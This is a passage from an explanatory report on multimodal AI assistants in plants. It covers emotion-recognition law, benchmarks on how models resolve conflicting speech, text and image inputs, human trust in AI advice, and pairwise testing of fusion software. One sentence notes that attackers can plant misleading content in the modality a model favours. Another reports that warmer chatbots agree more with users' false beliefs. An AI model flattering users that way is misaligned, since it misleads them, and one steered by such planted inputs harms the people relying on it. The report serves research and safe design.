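The ban would not cover a camera that detected a technician falling asleep in a plant, but one that showed a manager which technicians were frustrated would be illegal. A workload detector is harder to classify, because the Act does not list cognitive load among its example emotions. However, Baressi Šegota and colleagues' model used signs of sadness as an input, and an employer who installed a similar model would probably have to rely on the safety exception.

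A product's legal status can also depend on the vehicle it is used in. An assistant that infers anger from a driver's voice would be high-risk in a private car, but in a lorry, which is the driver's workplace, it would be banned unless the exception applied.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the same maximum for the newest prohibition. Enforcement is at an early stage. The Danish agency responsible for the emotion ban and several other prohibitions finished its first inspections for prohibited AI practices in September 2026, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). Outside the EU, Santiago (2026), in *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work*, reported in October that California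 was moving towards its own workplace ban.

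## How AI models choose between inputs that disagree

Inputs can conflict even when every sensor works. A technician may tell a plant's voice assistant that valve five is now open while the maintenance log loaded into the assistant still lists it as closed, or a camera may show a red tag on a pump while a typed note describes the tag as green. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) gives two everyday causes. A user may correct a mistake aloud while the conversation history keeps the earlier version, or a retrieved record may contradict what the user has just said.

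When inputs disagree, a fusion program with handwritten rules applies a rule that an engineer can read, such as "the newer input wins". An omni-modal model has no such rule. It breaks every input into small units called tokens, and components called attention heads determine how much each token contributes to the next step. Each head scores the tokens and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. With only two tokens, scores of 2 and 1 become weights of 0.73 and 0.27, while a gap of three points gives 0.95 and 0.05. A model can have more than a thousand heads, and the way they score tokens comes from training, so its developers cannot look up which input will win and have to test the model to find out.

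### When speech contradicts text

In February 2026 Billa released ALME, a set of 57,602 conflicts between speech and text in eight languages. Each item pairs a recording of a short sentence with a transcript in which one detail is wrong, such as a number, an adjective, a time or a missing "not". For example, the speaker might say "three cats" while the transcript has "five cats". The model chooses between two answers, one for each version. Its instructions include a warning that the transcript might be incorrect and a direction to answer from what it hears.

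The main measure is the *text dominance ratio*:

text dominance ratio = answers that followed the text / (answers that followed the text + answers that followed the audio)

A ratio of 0 means the model always followed the audio, and 1 means it always followed the text. Because the instructions gave priority to the audio, every answer that followed the text was a mistake.

In a further test of two of the models, Billa replaced the recording with a transcript from Whisper, a speech recogniser. The models then had to choose between two texts, with the same warnings about which to trust.

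| Model | Text dominance, audio against text | Text dominance, Whisper transcript against text | Accuracy with audio alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.6% | 1.6% | 97.2% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.9% | 92.7% |
| Ultravox | 48.8% | – | 82.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 63.2% | – | 77.9% |

Gemini answered 97.2% of questions correctly from the recording alone, so mishearing cannot explain most of its mistakes. The two versions of the test are not quite equivalent, because the transcript version left out 3,855 recordings in which Whisper got the key word wrong, and these were probably among the hardest to hear. But even if Gemini had followed the text on all of these, its ratio on the remaining recordings would be about 10.6%.

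How often the models followed the text depended heavily on the language. Gemini followed it in 8.1% of English conflicts, 30.2% of Japanese ones and 31.8% of Chinese ones. GPT-4o's rate ranged from 11.3% in English to 42.8% in Chinese. Qwen2-Audio followed the text more often in English (69.2%) than in Chinese (56.2%). A plant that tested its assistant only in English could therefore badly misjudge how it responds when a Chinese-speaking technician corrects a record.

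ALME's prompts put the transcript after the recording, which may have favoured the text. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) recreated some of ALME's conflicts between audio and text with synthetic speech and tested both orders. Qwen2-Audio chose the text about 70% of the time when the text came last, but only about half the time when the audio came last. Ultravox chose the text in 56% to 66% of cases in either order.

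Cho and colleagues also examined the internal components of these two models. When they disabled those most important for processing the text, Qwen2-Audio's share of audio-based answers rose from 33% to 82% in conflicts over adjectives. The model had therefore kept the spoken information, but its text processing had stopped that information from determining the answer.

All four ALME models are old by late-2026 standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to a product bought today. A buyer could, however, run the same kind of test on the product.

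### When an image, a sound and a text all differ

In *Tri-PvP*, Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 8,000 conflicts in which an image, a sound and a text each pointed to a different answer, such as three different animals. The image was either a photograph or a picture of a written sentence, and the sound was either a real recording, such as a cat meowing, or a synthetic voice speaking a sentence. The questions avoided words like "see" and "hear", and nothing suggested that one source was more reliable than another, so the best response was to point out the conflict.

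The benchmark tested five models on four combinations of image and sound, producing 20 sets of results. Answers based on the image alone were the most common type in 18 of them, often making up more than 60% of the total. Answers based on the sound alone usually made up less than 10%, and those based on text generally fell in between.

Few answers reported the conflict. Models reported it most often when all three inputs were sentences, at rates of 60.1% for Qwen2.5-Omni, 13.6% for MiniCPM-o 4.5, 11.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.2% for Gemma 4 and 1.5% for Qwen3-Omni. In most of the other sets, the rate was below 10%. These figures include answers that listed all three versions without choosing one. A technician who received any other answer would probably not know that the sources disagreed.

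The form of the evidence also affected which input the model relied on. When the image was a photograph, Gemma 4 relied on the audio alone in 0.9% of answers if the audio was a real sound, and in 25.4% if it was a spoken sentence. Piao and colleagues suggest that this is because developers often train the audio components of such models to recognise speech. In a plant, a model could therefore give more weight to a colleague's remark about a noisy bearing than to the noise itself.

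### Why no modality always wins

Taken together, ALME and Tri-PvP suggest a simple ranking, with images first, text second and sound last. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, found that no such ranking holds in general. They gave 13 models two passages that contradicted each other, one as ordinary text and one as a picture of text. Both passages also contradicted the answer that the model gave without any passage. They scored each model's preference as:

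preference = 100 × (picture answers − text answers) / (picture answers + text answers)

A model that followed the picture 60 times and the text 20 times would score +50. The table gives rounded scores for four of the models on two datasets, ConflictQA and NQ-Swap.

| Model | ConflictQA, picture first | ConflictQA, text first | NQ-Swap, picture first | NQ-Swap, text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +79 | +85 | +4 | +19 |
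| GPT-5.4 | +2 | +63 | +4 | +7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | −38 | +79 | −56 | +11 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −82 | −86 | −31 | −43 |

Qwen3-Omni favoured whichever passage came last, while LLaVA favoured the text in either order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the picture strongly on one dataset but only slightly on the other. Swapping the order reversed the preference of eight of the 13 models on ConflictQA and six on NQ-Swap. Lee and colleagues think the datasets differ because the conflicting passages in NQ-Swap are identical except for one name, whereas those in ConflictQA are entirely different texts.

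Even the software that prepares images can affect which source a model favours. In a simpler test with one passage at a time, Qwen2.5-VL scored +10, but its score fell to −37 when the researchers resized and divided its pictures the way LLaVA's software does. An update to image processing could therefore change this preference even if the model stays the same. Attackers can also exploit such preferences by putting misleading content in the modality that a model favours.

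Pictures of text are a special case, so these scores do not apply directly to camera views. Tri-PvP also found order effects. When all three inputs were sentences, Qwen2.5-Omni relied on the image in 12% of answers when the image came first and 44% when it came last. Gemma 4 showed the opposite pattern, relying on the image in 76% of answers when it came first and 46% when it came last. When the researchers used photographs and averaged over every order, both models still relied on images most often, so the ranking may fairly describe those models in that setting.

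Image quality also affects which input a model follows. In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) gradually blurred images that conflicted with the accompanying text and recorded Qwen3-VL's answers.

| Image | Correct with the image alone | Followed the image in a conflict | Followed the text in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% | 47.3% | 42.2% |
| Light blur | 84.1% | 40.0% | 49.3% |
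| Medium blur | 77.4% | 14.1% | 74.0% |
| Heavy blur | 65.1% | 3.2% | 84.7% |

With heavy blur, the model could still answer about two-thirds of the questions from the image alone, but it followed the image in only 3% of cases where the image and the text disagreed. Giving less weight to a blurred image is reasonable in principle, and the formula for combining two human senses does the same. But that formula blends the two estimates, whereas the model has to choose one answer. The image and the text had nearly equal influence before the blurring, so a small loss of image quality was probably enough to switch many answers to the one in the text.

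The sharpness of an image also doesn't indicate whether a typed note is out of date. If grease on a plant's camera lens blurs the image, a model could rely on a week-old note instead, even though the valve's position is still visible in the image.

### Different answers to the same content

Models can also give different answers when the inputs do not conflict. *XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,220 multiple-choice questions, each in six versions. Every version presents the material to be identified in one modality (text, sound, or an image or video) and the four options in another.

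When the answer options were written, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, chose correctly 88.6% of the time from visual material and 71.0% of the time from sound. People scored 95.6% and 92.4%, a gap of about three percentage points compared with the model's nearly 18. In the two versions without text, the model scored about 60%. In one example, it recognised the sound of a didgeridoo when the options were words but picked the wrong instrument when they were pictures.

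Adding sound to vision did not always help. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 88.6% to 89.8%, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 85.2% to 79.8%. A designer who adds a microphone to a camera should therefore check that the combination does better than the camera alone.

van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, ran a stricter test, in which they presented the same question as text, as a picture of the text and as a mixture. They counted only questions that the model had transcribed correctly from the picture, so misreading could not explain the differences. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer in all three forms for 90.7% of questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 90.3%. The lowest of the 15 models managed 6.6%.

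In a harder version, with ten differently styled pictures of each question, GPT-5-mini's consistency fell to 67.6%, and InternVL3-14B did best, at 72.1%. Some of that drop is inevitable, because more versions have to match. Resolution and text colour affected accuracy, but font made little difference.

Newer models have come out since these two studies, so current figures may be better. The scores also come mostly from recognition tasks and exam-style questions, which may be harder than reading a valve's label.

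### Telling the model which input to trust

The cheapest remedy is a better instruction. Billa tried four on Gemini 2.0 Flash, using the English and Japanese conflicts.

| Instruction | Text dominance ratio |
|---|---|
| The transcript may be incorrect, so answer from what you hear | 19.0% |
| The transcript is deliberately corrupted | 3.8% |
| Ignore the transcript completely | 7.9% |
| Transcribe the audio first, then answer from that | 33.0% |

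The "deliberately corrupted" warning was accurate in this test because every transcript contained an error. Most records in a plant are correct, and a model that treats them all as corrupt may ignore correct information. Attaching a specific cue to each record, such as its date, would make more sense, but ALME did not test this.

Transcribing first raised the ratio by 14 percentage points. Billa suggests that writing out the speech makes the model rely more on text. The wording may also have contributed, because this prompt left out the reminder that the transcript might be incorrect. Van Sprang and colleagues tested a similar instruction on pictures of text. It raised one Qwen model's accuracy by 10.1 points on a set of equations but lowered it by 3.5 points on a general exam.

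The same instruction can also make one model more balanced and another less so. When Lee and colleagues told models to consider the text and the picture together, GPT-5.4's preference score for ConflictQA with the picture first went from +2 to +71, while Qwen2.5-VL's went from −69 to −18. A company that switches models therefore needs to retest any instruction that worked for the old one.

In ALME, transcribing the speech with a separate program, as a cascade does, worked much better than asking the model to transcribe it. Whisper got the key word wrong in 6.7% of recordings. If every such error led to a wrong answer, and Gemini followed the wrong text in 1.6% of the other cases, the total error rate would be about 8.2%, about half the 16.6% with direct audio. For Chinese, where Whisper missed 15.2% of key words, the total would be at most about 17%, compared with 31.8% with direct audio.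 A newer model that takes audio directly may have closed the gap.

### Changing how the model weighs its inputs

Other remedies change the model's calculations while it produces an answer. Piao and colleagues used *contrastive decoding*, which runs the model twice for each word, once with all the inputs and once with only the audio and the question. The software multiplies the audio-only score by 1.5, then subtracts half of the full-input score.

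Suppose the photograph shows a dog and the recording is of a cat. With all the inputs, "dog" scores 5 and "cat" scores 3. With audio alone, "dog" scores 2 and "cat" scores 4. The new scores are 0.5 for "dog" and 4.5 for "cat". The method also excludes words that were very unlikely given the full input, to keep the subtraction from producing nonsense.

In practice, it mostly led Gemma 4 to report the conflict instead of following the audio. When all three inputs were sentences, the share of answers based on the image fell from 74.9% to 38.8%, and the share that reported the conflict rose from 7.2% to 38.6%. The share based on the text also rose, by 2.2 to 13.5 percentage points depending on the combination. Accuracy on a general test fell from 38.4% to 37.4%.

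Pan and colleagues instead adjusted the attention heads. Using ten examples, they found 30 heads that strongly affected which input the model followed, then increased the weight these heads gave to the trusted input. When the image was the trusted source, Qwen3-VL followed it in 79.5% of conflicts, up from 47.3%. With only a plain instruction to answer from the image, it did so in 61.1%. The adjustment requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model through an online service usually cannot make it.

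Removing the text altogether would have done better still in these conflicts, since the model scored 85.4% with the image alone. But when the text agreed with the image, having both raised accuracy to 94.5%. If the image is always right and a share *c* of cases involve a conflict, the unadjusted model's accuracy with both inputs is:

94.5 × (1 − *c*) + 47.3 × *c*

This equals 85.4 when *c* is about 19%. Below that level, keeping the text gives more correct answers overall. A safety engineer might still remove the text if mistakes made when the inputs conflict were more dangerous than other mistakes.

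Training has had mixed results. When Billa trained the language part of Ultravox on conflicting inputs, the model's text dominance ratio fell from 49.4% to 25.5%. But its accuracy with audio alone also fell, from 80.1% to 56.3%, barely better than guessing between two options. Training only the part that connects the audio to the language model raised the ratio to 75.9%.

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL to give the correct answer despite a misleading picture. The training reduced the model's preference for the picture from +74 to +52 when the text came first, but hardly changed its preference for the text when the picture came first (from −69 to −67, where negative scores favor the text). A second method, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, strengthened that preference for the text from −69 to −88.

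Some of these methods aim to balance the inputs, which doesn't ensure that the model follows the correct one. Cho and colleagues copied audio information from a model's later stages into its earlier ones, which raised the average share of answers that followed the audio from 35% to 46%, with an even split as their reference point. But if a technician has just corrected an old record, following the correction 46% of the time would still be a failure, because the assistant should follow it every time.

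### Detecting the conflict and asking the user

A system that detects conflicts can leave the model unadjusted when its inputs agree. Pan and colleagues had Qwen3-VL process the image and the text separately, compared the words it was most likely to produce from each, and adjusted its attention heads more strongly when the two sets of words differed. This kept most of the benefit of having both inputs when they agreed, but processing them separately takes extra time.

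Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, asked Qwen2.5-Omni, Gemma 4 and MiniCPM-o 4.5 the same questions with audio and with images. A simple classifier could tell from the models' internal states whether the two answers differed, with an accuracy of 64% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. But the classifier needs the internal states from both versions, and by then a program can just compare the two answers, so it cannot provide an earlier warning. Altering the signal the classifier detects left the answers almost unchanged, so the signal offers no obvious way to repair the inconsistency.

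Comparing separate answers could also produce mostly false alarms, as with the overload detectors described earlier, because a model can give inconsistent answers even when the inputs match. If 2% of a plant's cases involved a real conflict, and the model gave inconsistent answers in 9.3% of the others, as GPT-5-mini did in the three-form test, only about 18% of the alarms would be correct. False alarms might be less common for simple questions about valves, but the plant would have to measure how often they occur.

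When inputs disagree, the system could also ask the user, as the castle-building system does when its confidence is low. None of these studies tested this, and models rarely reported conflicts in Tri-PvP, which suggests that designers should not rely on the model to ask unprompted. A separate program could compare the answers and trigger the question. The question should name both sources, for example "The log from Monday lists valve five as closed, but you said it is open. Which is right?" Once the technician answers, the software should correct the log, or the same conflict will recur with the next command.

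Questions take time and attention, so they suit actions that can wait. If either input calls for an emergency stop, the machine should stop first and ask afterwards. A valve's position sensor may resolve the disagreement without a question, provided that the software gives its reading priority by a fixed rule rather than passing it to the model as one more input to weigh.

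## What users understand of the system

Good results do not show that users understand the system. When a model receives two conflicting inputs, it may follow one without reporting the conflict and still be right. A technician who acts on its answer then does the right thing without knowing there was any doubt.

In a four-week MIT Media Lab study, 67 people tried to spot fake news in headlines paired with images. They were 21% more accurate while a chatbot was helping them, MIT News reports. But they did not necessarily get better at judging without it, and some got worse.

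An accurate system can also give poor results because its users do not know what it needs from them. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a study in which people using chatbots identified a medical problem about 35% of the time, compared with more than 40% for people using Google. The chatbots, state of the art in late 2024, had enough medical knowledge, but participants tended to give them information bit by bit and sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis.

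### What to test

A technician working with a plant's AI assistant needs to know what the system picked up from sound and images, what state it is in, why it gives the advice it does and when it may be wrong. In human-factors research, *situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. *Mode awareness* is knowing what state the machine is in and how that state changes its behaviour.

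Suppose an assistant responds to "close valve five" by proposing the action in "suggest" mode and by closing the valve in "act" mode. A technician who has lost track of the mode can give the correct command and still cause an accident. A spoken announcement of the mode lasts only a second, so the interface also needs a constant indicator, such as a lamp.

Researchers can test understanding in several ways:

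| Test | Example in a plant | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | After the task, the technician names the valves that the assistant closed | Cannot separate forgetting from never having noticed |
| Prediction | The technician says what the assistant will do next | Routine actions are easy to guess |
| Situation-awareness probe | Researchers pause a simulation, blank the screens and ask which alarms are active | The pause interrupts the work, and the questions hint at what to watch |
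| Planted error | The assistant reports that an open valve is closed | People who expect errors look harder for them |
| Matched reliance | Researchers compare how often the technician follows right and wrong advice | Needs many cases with known answers |

The difference between performance and understanding is clearest when a user follows right and wrong advice at the same rate. Suppose a technician follows 90% of the assistant's right advice and 90% of its wrong advice. If the advice is right 95% of the time and each decision has two options, the technician will decide correctly 86% of the time without being able to tell good advice from bad.

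### Performance, memory and prediction

*Cognition in the cockpit* (Rochon, Karran and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of teaching 30 flight-school students in a simulator. One group heard a synthetic instructor, another read the instructions, and a third heard the instructor while a list of objectives stayed on the screen. The students flew a route with instructions, then flew back without them. Each flight took about 30 minutes.

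An experienced pilot scored recordings of the flights. Neither these scores nor the NASA-TLX ratings nor pupil size differed significantly between the groups. But with about ten students per group, any difference between two groups smaller than about 1.3 standard deviations would probably not have reached significance, so the experiment does not show that the three methods impose the same load. It also does not support the paper's concluding claim that listening and looking at the same time overwhelmed the learners.

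On the flight back, students who had only heard the instructions looked back and forth between the instruments and the outside view less regularly than the other students. Rochon and colleagues treat regular scanning as more efficient and closer to how experts scan, but they also cite research in which experts scanned less regularly than novices. The teaching method seems to have had a lasting effect on the students' attention, but it is unclear which group understood more. Pausing the flight to ask which checkpoint came next would have tested understanding more directly.

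*Attention, Action, and Memory* (Elgohary and Chen, 2025) tested what people remembered. Twelve people each read four articles, two with a trackpad and two with an interface that tracked their gaze and let them scroll and zoom with hand gestures. They took a nine-question quiz on each article immediately and again the next day.

| Quiz | Trackpad | Gaze and gestures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
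| Immediate | 7.88 | 7.38 | 0.50 (p = 0.067) |
| Next day | 7.25 | 6.42 | 0.83 (p = 0.015) |

Only the next-day difference of 0.83 points was statistically significant, but 0.50 points of it had already appeared in the immediate quiz. Participants may therefore have taken in less while reading with gaze and gestures, rather than forgotten more quickly afterward. They spent almost the same time on each article with both interfaces. All 12 said that gaze and gestures took more mental effort, although the paper gives workload ratings only for that interface.

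The quizzes covered the articles, not the interface. They are relevant to safety because a technician thinking about how to make a gesture may take in less of what the display shows.

Prediction was the weak point in *Exploring multimodal AI-XR interactions for software development* (Zakharov, Markin and colleagues, November 2026), a study of AI in extended reality, which places virtual objects around the user. Professional developers explored unfamiliar AI-generated code in a headset. Four tried a version that faded code once they had looked at it, and some of them lost the context or found the changes distracting. The researchers then built a version that offered to replace a block of code with a short description of its purpose, and eight other developers tried it.

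When a developer's head had pointed at a block of code for long enough, the system offered a description of it, which the developer could accept or decline. But head orientation did not reveal how much detail the developers wanted. Someone who faces a block for a long time may have finished with it or may be struggling to understand it. One participant wanted descriptions of difficult blocks before the system would offer them, and later said, "I don't understand what will appear." Another mistook a description for an ordinary code comment.

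Average workload was fairly low, at 28.6 out of 100 on the raw NASA-TLX, so an interface can be undemanding and still hard to predict. The study had no comparison condition. Eye tracking might have shown more precisely where the developers directed their attention, but it would not have shown whether they wanted to see less.

### Noticing errors by ear

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants received identically worded information from a voice assistant, a chatbot that typed it out, or a static encyclopedia entry. Half the topics contained deliberate factual errors or contradictions, and participants rated how credible each passage was.

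In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate passages from inaccurate ones when they heard them than when they read static text. Results for the typing chatbot were less consistent. People did better with it than with the voice in the first experiment but not in the second, where they also did worse than with static text. Brand names such as Alexa and Wikipedia made no reliable difference.

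In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 people received answers from a simulated language model as text alone or as text with a synthetic voice. Those who also heard the voice rated the information as more accurate. One likely reason is that listeners usually cannot go back over a sentence as readers can, but this does not fully explain the result, because the people who heard the voice could also read the text. A later analysis, *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, found that the voice raised accuracy ratings across age groups.

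Ratings do not measure decisions, however, and other findings are mixed. Tessitore and colleagues found no difference in perceived truthfulness between spoken and written ChatGPT. *What's the Difference?* (2026), which compares human-like and machine-like voices for medical self-diagnosis, notes that people often rate human-like voices as more trustworthy, but that the evidence for effects on behaviour is inconsistent. Participants in Anderl and colleagues' experiments only watched, read or listened, whereas an operator who has to act on a spoken valve number may listen more critically.

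### Friendly systems and wrong answers

Developers can also make a system sound warm or sympathetic, but this can change what it says. The University of Oxford (2026) reported that warmer chatbots were more likely to agree with users' incorrect beliefs. To test whether a warm tone alone affects trust, researchers therefore have to keep the content the same.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a text chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Some participants used a neutral chatbot, and others used one that added emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!" Both versions gave the same initial answers, and everyone could check them online.

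When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high with the warm version (p = 0.030). Accuracy did not change reliably. Agreement with wrong answers can rise without accuracy falling because there were four options, so a participant who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large but fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Warmth may have made people more willing to agree in general, rather than worse at spotting errors.

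*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that warmth had no significant effect on trust and, on its own, made the assistant less persuasive. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that in discussions of opinions, people trusted a deliberately objective AI less than the standard version (3.73 versus 4.26 out of 5). A developer who adjusts an assistant to raise its trust ratings could therefore make it less objective.

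There is less evidence on emotionally responsive voices. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that studies with people mostly concern attentive listening and conversation with robots or virtual characters. It warns that users may perceive empathy in a system that does not understand emotion, and that timing and tone of voice can affect what people will authorise. This is a good reason for a plant's assistant to ask for permission in the same plain way every time.

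Designers also cannot count on users to check a chatbot's wrong answers. Of Yazan and colleagues' participants, 82 consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Whether the chatbot was right made no reliable difference to whether participants checked its answers, but those who trusted chatbots more checked less often.

### When explanations persuade

Showing users how each input contributed to a conclusion might help them decide when to trust it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. An AI model assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together. Some participants saw only the assessment based on both, while others saw all three. Half of each group also received written explanations.

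The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore gave no information about whether the advice was correct.

| Separate verdicts | Shown to participants? | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | No | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agreed | Yes | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed | No | 68.8% | 46.2% |
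| Disagreed | Yes | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Participants followed the advice more often when they could see that the verdicts agreed, whether or not the advice was correct. Seeing a disagreement had almost no effect. A technician might likewise become less careful when the camera and the maintenance log seem to agree, but not look more closely when they disagree.

Across all the cars, showing the separate verdicts made people 4.9 percentage points more likely to follow correct advice and 6.1 points less likely to override wrong advice. Because most of the advice was correct, overall accuracy rose by about 2 points, though not significantly. If people behaved the same way with a worse system, the display would reduce their accuracy if less than about 55% of the advice was correct.

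Participants could have been more accurate by trusting the AI more, without understanding anything about the individual cars. Following every verdict would have given 75% accuracy, while the group given separate verdicts and explanations reached 66.9%.

The two separate verdicts came from the same model, so they could share its mistakes, much as a light and a buzzer can share a faulty sensor. Still, trusting sources that agree is often reasonable, and in a real system agreement may well predict accuracy. It did not in this study, but participants got no feedback that could have taught them this.

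Written explanations improved overall accuracy by roughly 3 points. People followed more of the right advice, but the rate at which they overrode wrong advice did not change reliably, so the data do not show that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, written reasoning significantly increased people's reliance on wrong suggestions, but highlighting the relevant passages did not. This may be because highlights only direct users to the evidence, while written reasoning also gives them an argument for a conclusion.

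Little is known about whether spoken explanations are more or less persuasive than other kinds. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of research on explanation interfaces, found only one paper that used spoken language. Anderl and colleagues' results suggest caution.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to show the recognised command before acting on it. For example, the system could display "Close valve five" and highlight the valve on a plan of the plant, so the technician can see which words it recognised and which valve it selected. *Toward a Unified Framework for Collaborative Design of Human-AI Interaction* proposes also listing the signals behind each interpretation, such as a spoken "resize" matching a gesture at 85% and gaze confirming the target. The user could then accept, reject or change the interpretation.

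The framework has not been tested with users, and its authors acknowledge that it may not suit split-second decisions. Poor sensing would also make its explanations misleading. Feedback also takes attention. Elgohary and Chen's interface displayed a moving bubble where it estimated the reader was looking, and many participants found the bubble and the gestures distracting. A plant's interface should probably show the final command in a fixed place and keep the signals on a page the technician can open when something looks wrong.

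Asking users to confirm an action gives them a chance to stop a mistake, but frequent requests encourage them to approve automatically. Zakharov and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its programming tool, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission requests. The figure alone does not show carelessness, since most of those requests may have deserved approval, but Anthropic did describe approval fatigue.

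Confirming only risky actions also saves time. If a technician gives 200 commands in a shift and each confirmation takes three seconds, confirming all of them takes ten minutes, while confirming only the ten that could do harm takes 30 seconds. But somebody has to decide which actions are risky, and an action's risk can change. For example, closing valve four may be harmless until a certain pump starts. None of the experiments described here compared confirming every action with confirming only the risky ones.

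Mishra and colleagues suggest marking which input a conclusion rests on by showing the separate verdicts only when they disagree. This would avoid the persuasive effect of agreement, but they did not test it, and users might learn that no warning means agreement and relax anyway. A conflict message would probably need to explain what the disagreement means for the advice. Showing the system's confidence may also help if the confidence values are reliable. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing confidence brought people's reliance closer to the AI's actual accuracy.

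The last remedy is a manual control that stays in the same place and works the same way whatever the AI does. Some of Zakharov and colleagues' participants had to search for controls that appeared and disappeared, and one asked for a permanent arrow beside the code. The researchers recommend stable manual access and easy reversal but have not tested them. In a plant, the control should also work when the model or its network connection fails.

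A manual fallback takes up panel space, and operators need to practice using it regularly. MIT News mentions a 2025 study in which doctors who used AI became worse at detecting cancer on their own. A technician who has closed valves by voice for a year may be slow to find the handwheel, so drills should include shifts without the assistant.

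## Why verification gets harder with each added modality

Each modality in an interface can work well alone and still cause a fault in combination with another. An interface that accepts speech, pointing, gaze and touch therefore takes much longer to test than a handwheel, which an engineer can test in an afternoon by turning it both ways and watching the valve.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose a plant wants such an interface to work under five conditions for each modality:

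| Modality | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Quiet room | Alarm sounding | Colleague talking | Strong accent | Face mask |
| Pointing | Bare hand | Glove | Tool in hand | Left hand | Second person's hand in view |
| Gaze | No glasses | Safety glasses | Glare | Low light | Head turned |
| Touch | Clean screen | Wet screen | Greasy screen | Double tap | Slow press |

For an interface with four inputs and five test conditions per input, checking each condition separately takes 20 tests. But the conditions can occur together. A technician may speak through a mask and point with a tool while glare hits the eye tracker and the touchscreen is wet. There are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5, or 625, such combinations. The four inputs can also reach the fusion software in 24 different orders, which makes 15,000 cases. At two minutes each, testing them all would take 500 hours.

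A fifth modality with five conditions would add only five separate checks but raise the number of cases to 375,000 and the time to 12,500 hours. These figures cover a single command. Madani, Oriat and colleagues, in *Synchronous Testing of Multimodal Systems*, point out that such software must handle a huge variety of input sequences, and a fault may appear only after a particular series of commands.

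Engineers therefore often use *pairwise testing*, which covers every pair of conditions from different modalities at least once. It relies on most faults needing only one or two conditions to appear. Four modalities with five conditions each form six pairs of modalities, and each pair has 25 combinations of conditions, so there are 150 combinations to cover. Each test covers six of them, so the minimum is 25 tests.

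The engineer can reach that minimum by running every combination of a speech condition *s* and a pointing condition *p*. In each test, the gaze condition is the remainder when *s* + *p* is divided by 5, and the touch condition is the remainder when *s* + 2*p* is divided by 5. For example, if an alarm is sounding (speech condition 1) and the technician is holding a tool (pointing condition 2), the test uses gaze condition 3 (low light) and touch condition 0 (a clean screen). Across the 25 tests, every pair of conditions from two different modalities occurs exactly once.

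The method extends to six modalities without extra tests, but its 25 tests then cover only 0.16% of the possible combinations, down from 4% with four modalities.

The tests can easily miss faults that need three conditions. In this recipe, every test that combines an alarm with a tool in hand uses a clean screen, so the tests will not reveal a fault that appears only when the screen is wet as well. The 25 tests cover only 100 of the 500 possible combinations of three conditions, and covering all 500 takes 125 tests.

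Pairwise tests also leave out the order in which inputs arrive unless the engineer adds it. Running each of the 25 tests twice, the second time with the inputs in reverse order, covers every pair of conditions with either input first and takes only 50 tests. It can still miss a fault that depends on the order of three inputs, such as one that occurs when a tap on the screen between a word and a gesture restarts a timer.

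### Faults in the Grenoble fusion software

In 2004 and 2005, Dupuy-Chessa and colleagues in Grenoble used a tool called Tobias to generate such combinations and test the fusion software in the FACET cockpit prototype. One scenario sent six events to a fusion component. Two of the events could each arrive on time or late, one was fixed, and each of the other three could go to any of three inputs, on time or late. Tobias expanded this scenario into 2 × 6 × 1 × 6 × 2 × 6, or 864, tests within seconds. All 19 schemas, or test templates, produced about 6,000 tests.

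In the tests, one of 32 events disappeared when they arrived at a high rate. Components also passed on events too old to belong to the current command, so an old gesture could have completed a new spoken request.

Another fault affected the component that was supposed to act only when two inputs carried the same information. It compared the size of the data instead of the content. In a plant, "close valve 5" and "close valve 9" have the same number of characters, so software with this fault might treat the two contradictory commands as matching. Dupuy-Chessa and colleagues comment that the code is correct if the devices always send consistent data. But designers require redundant inputs because devices may send inconsistent data.

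Simple tests would have missed some of the faults. The component that accepted either input or both passed all 128 tests in which five events arrived within one temporal window. When the researchers changed its settings while it was running, it failed 71 of 196 tests. They traced 66 of those failures to the software and five to mistakes in the specification. The counts are approximate because timing varied between runs, so the same test could pass once and fail the next.

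### Deciding whether a test has passed

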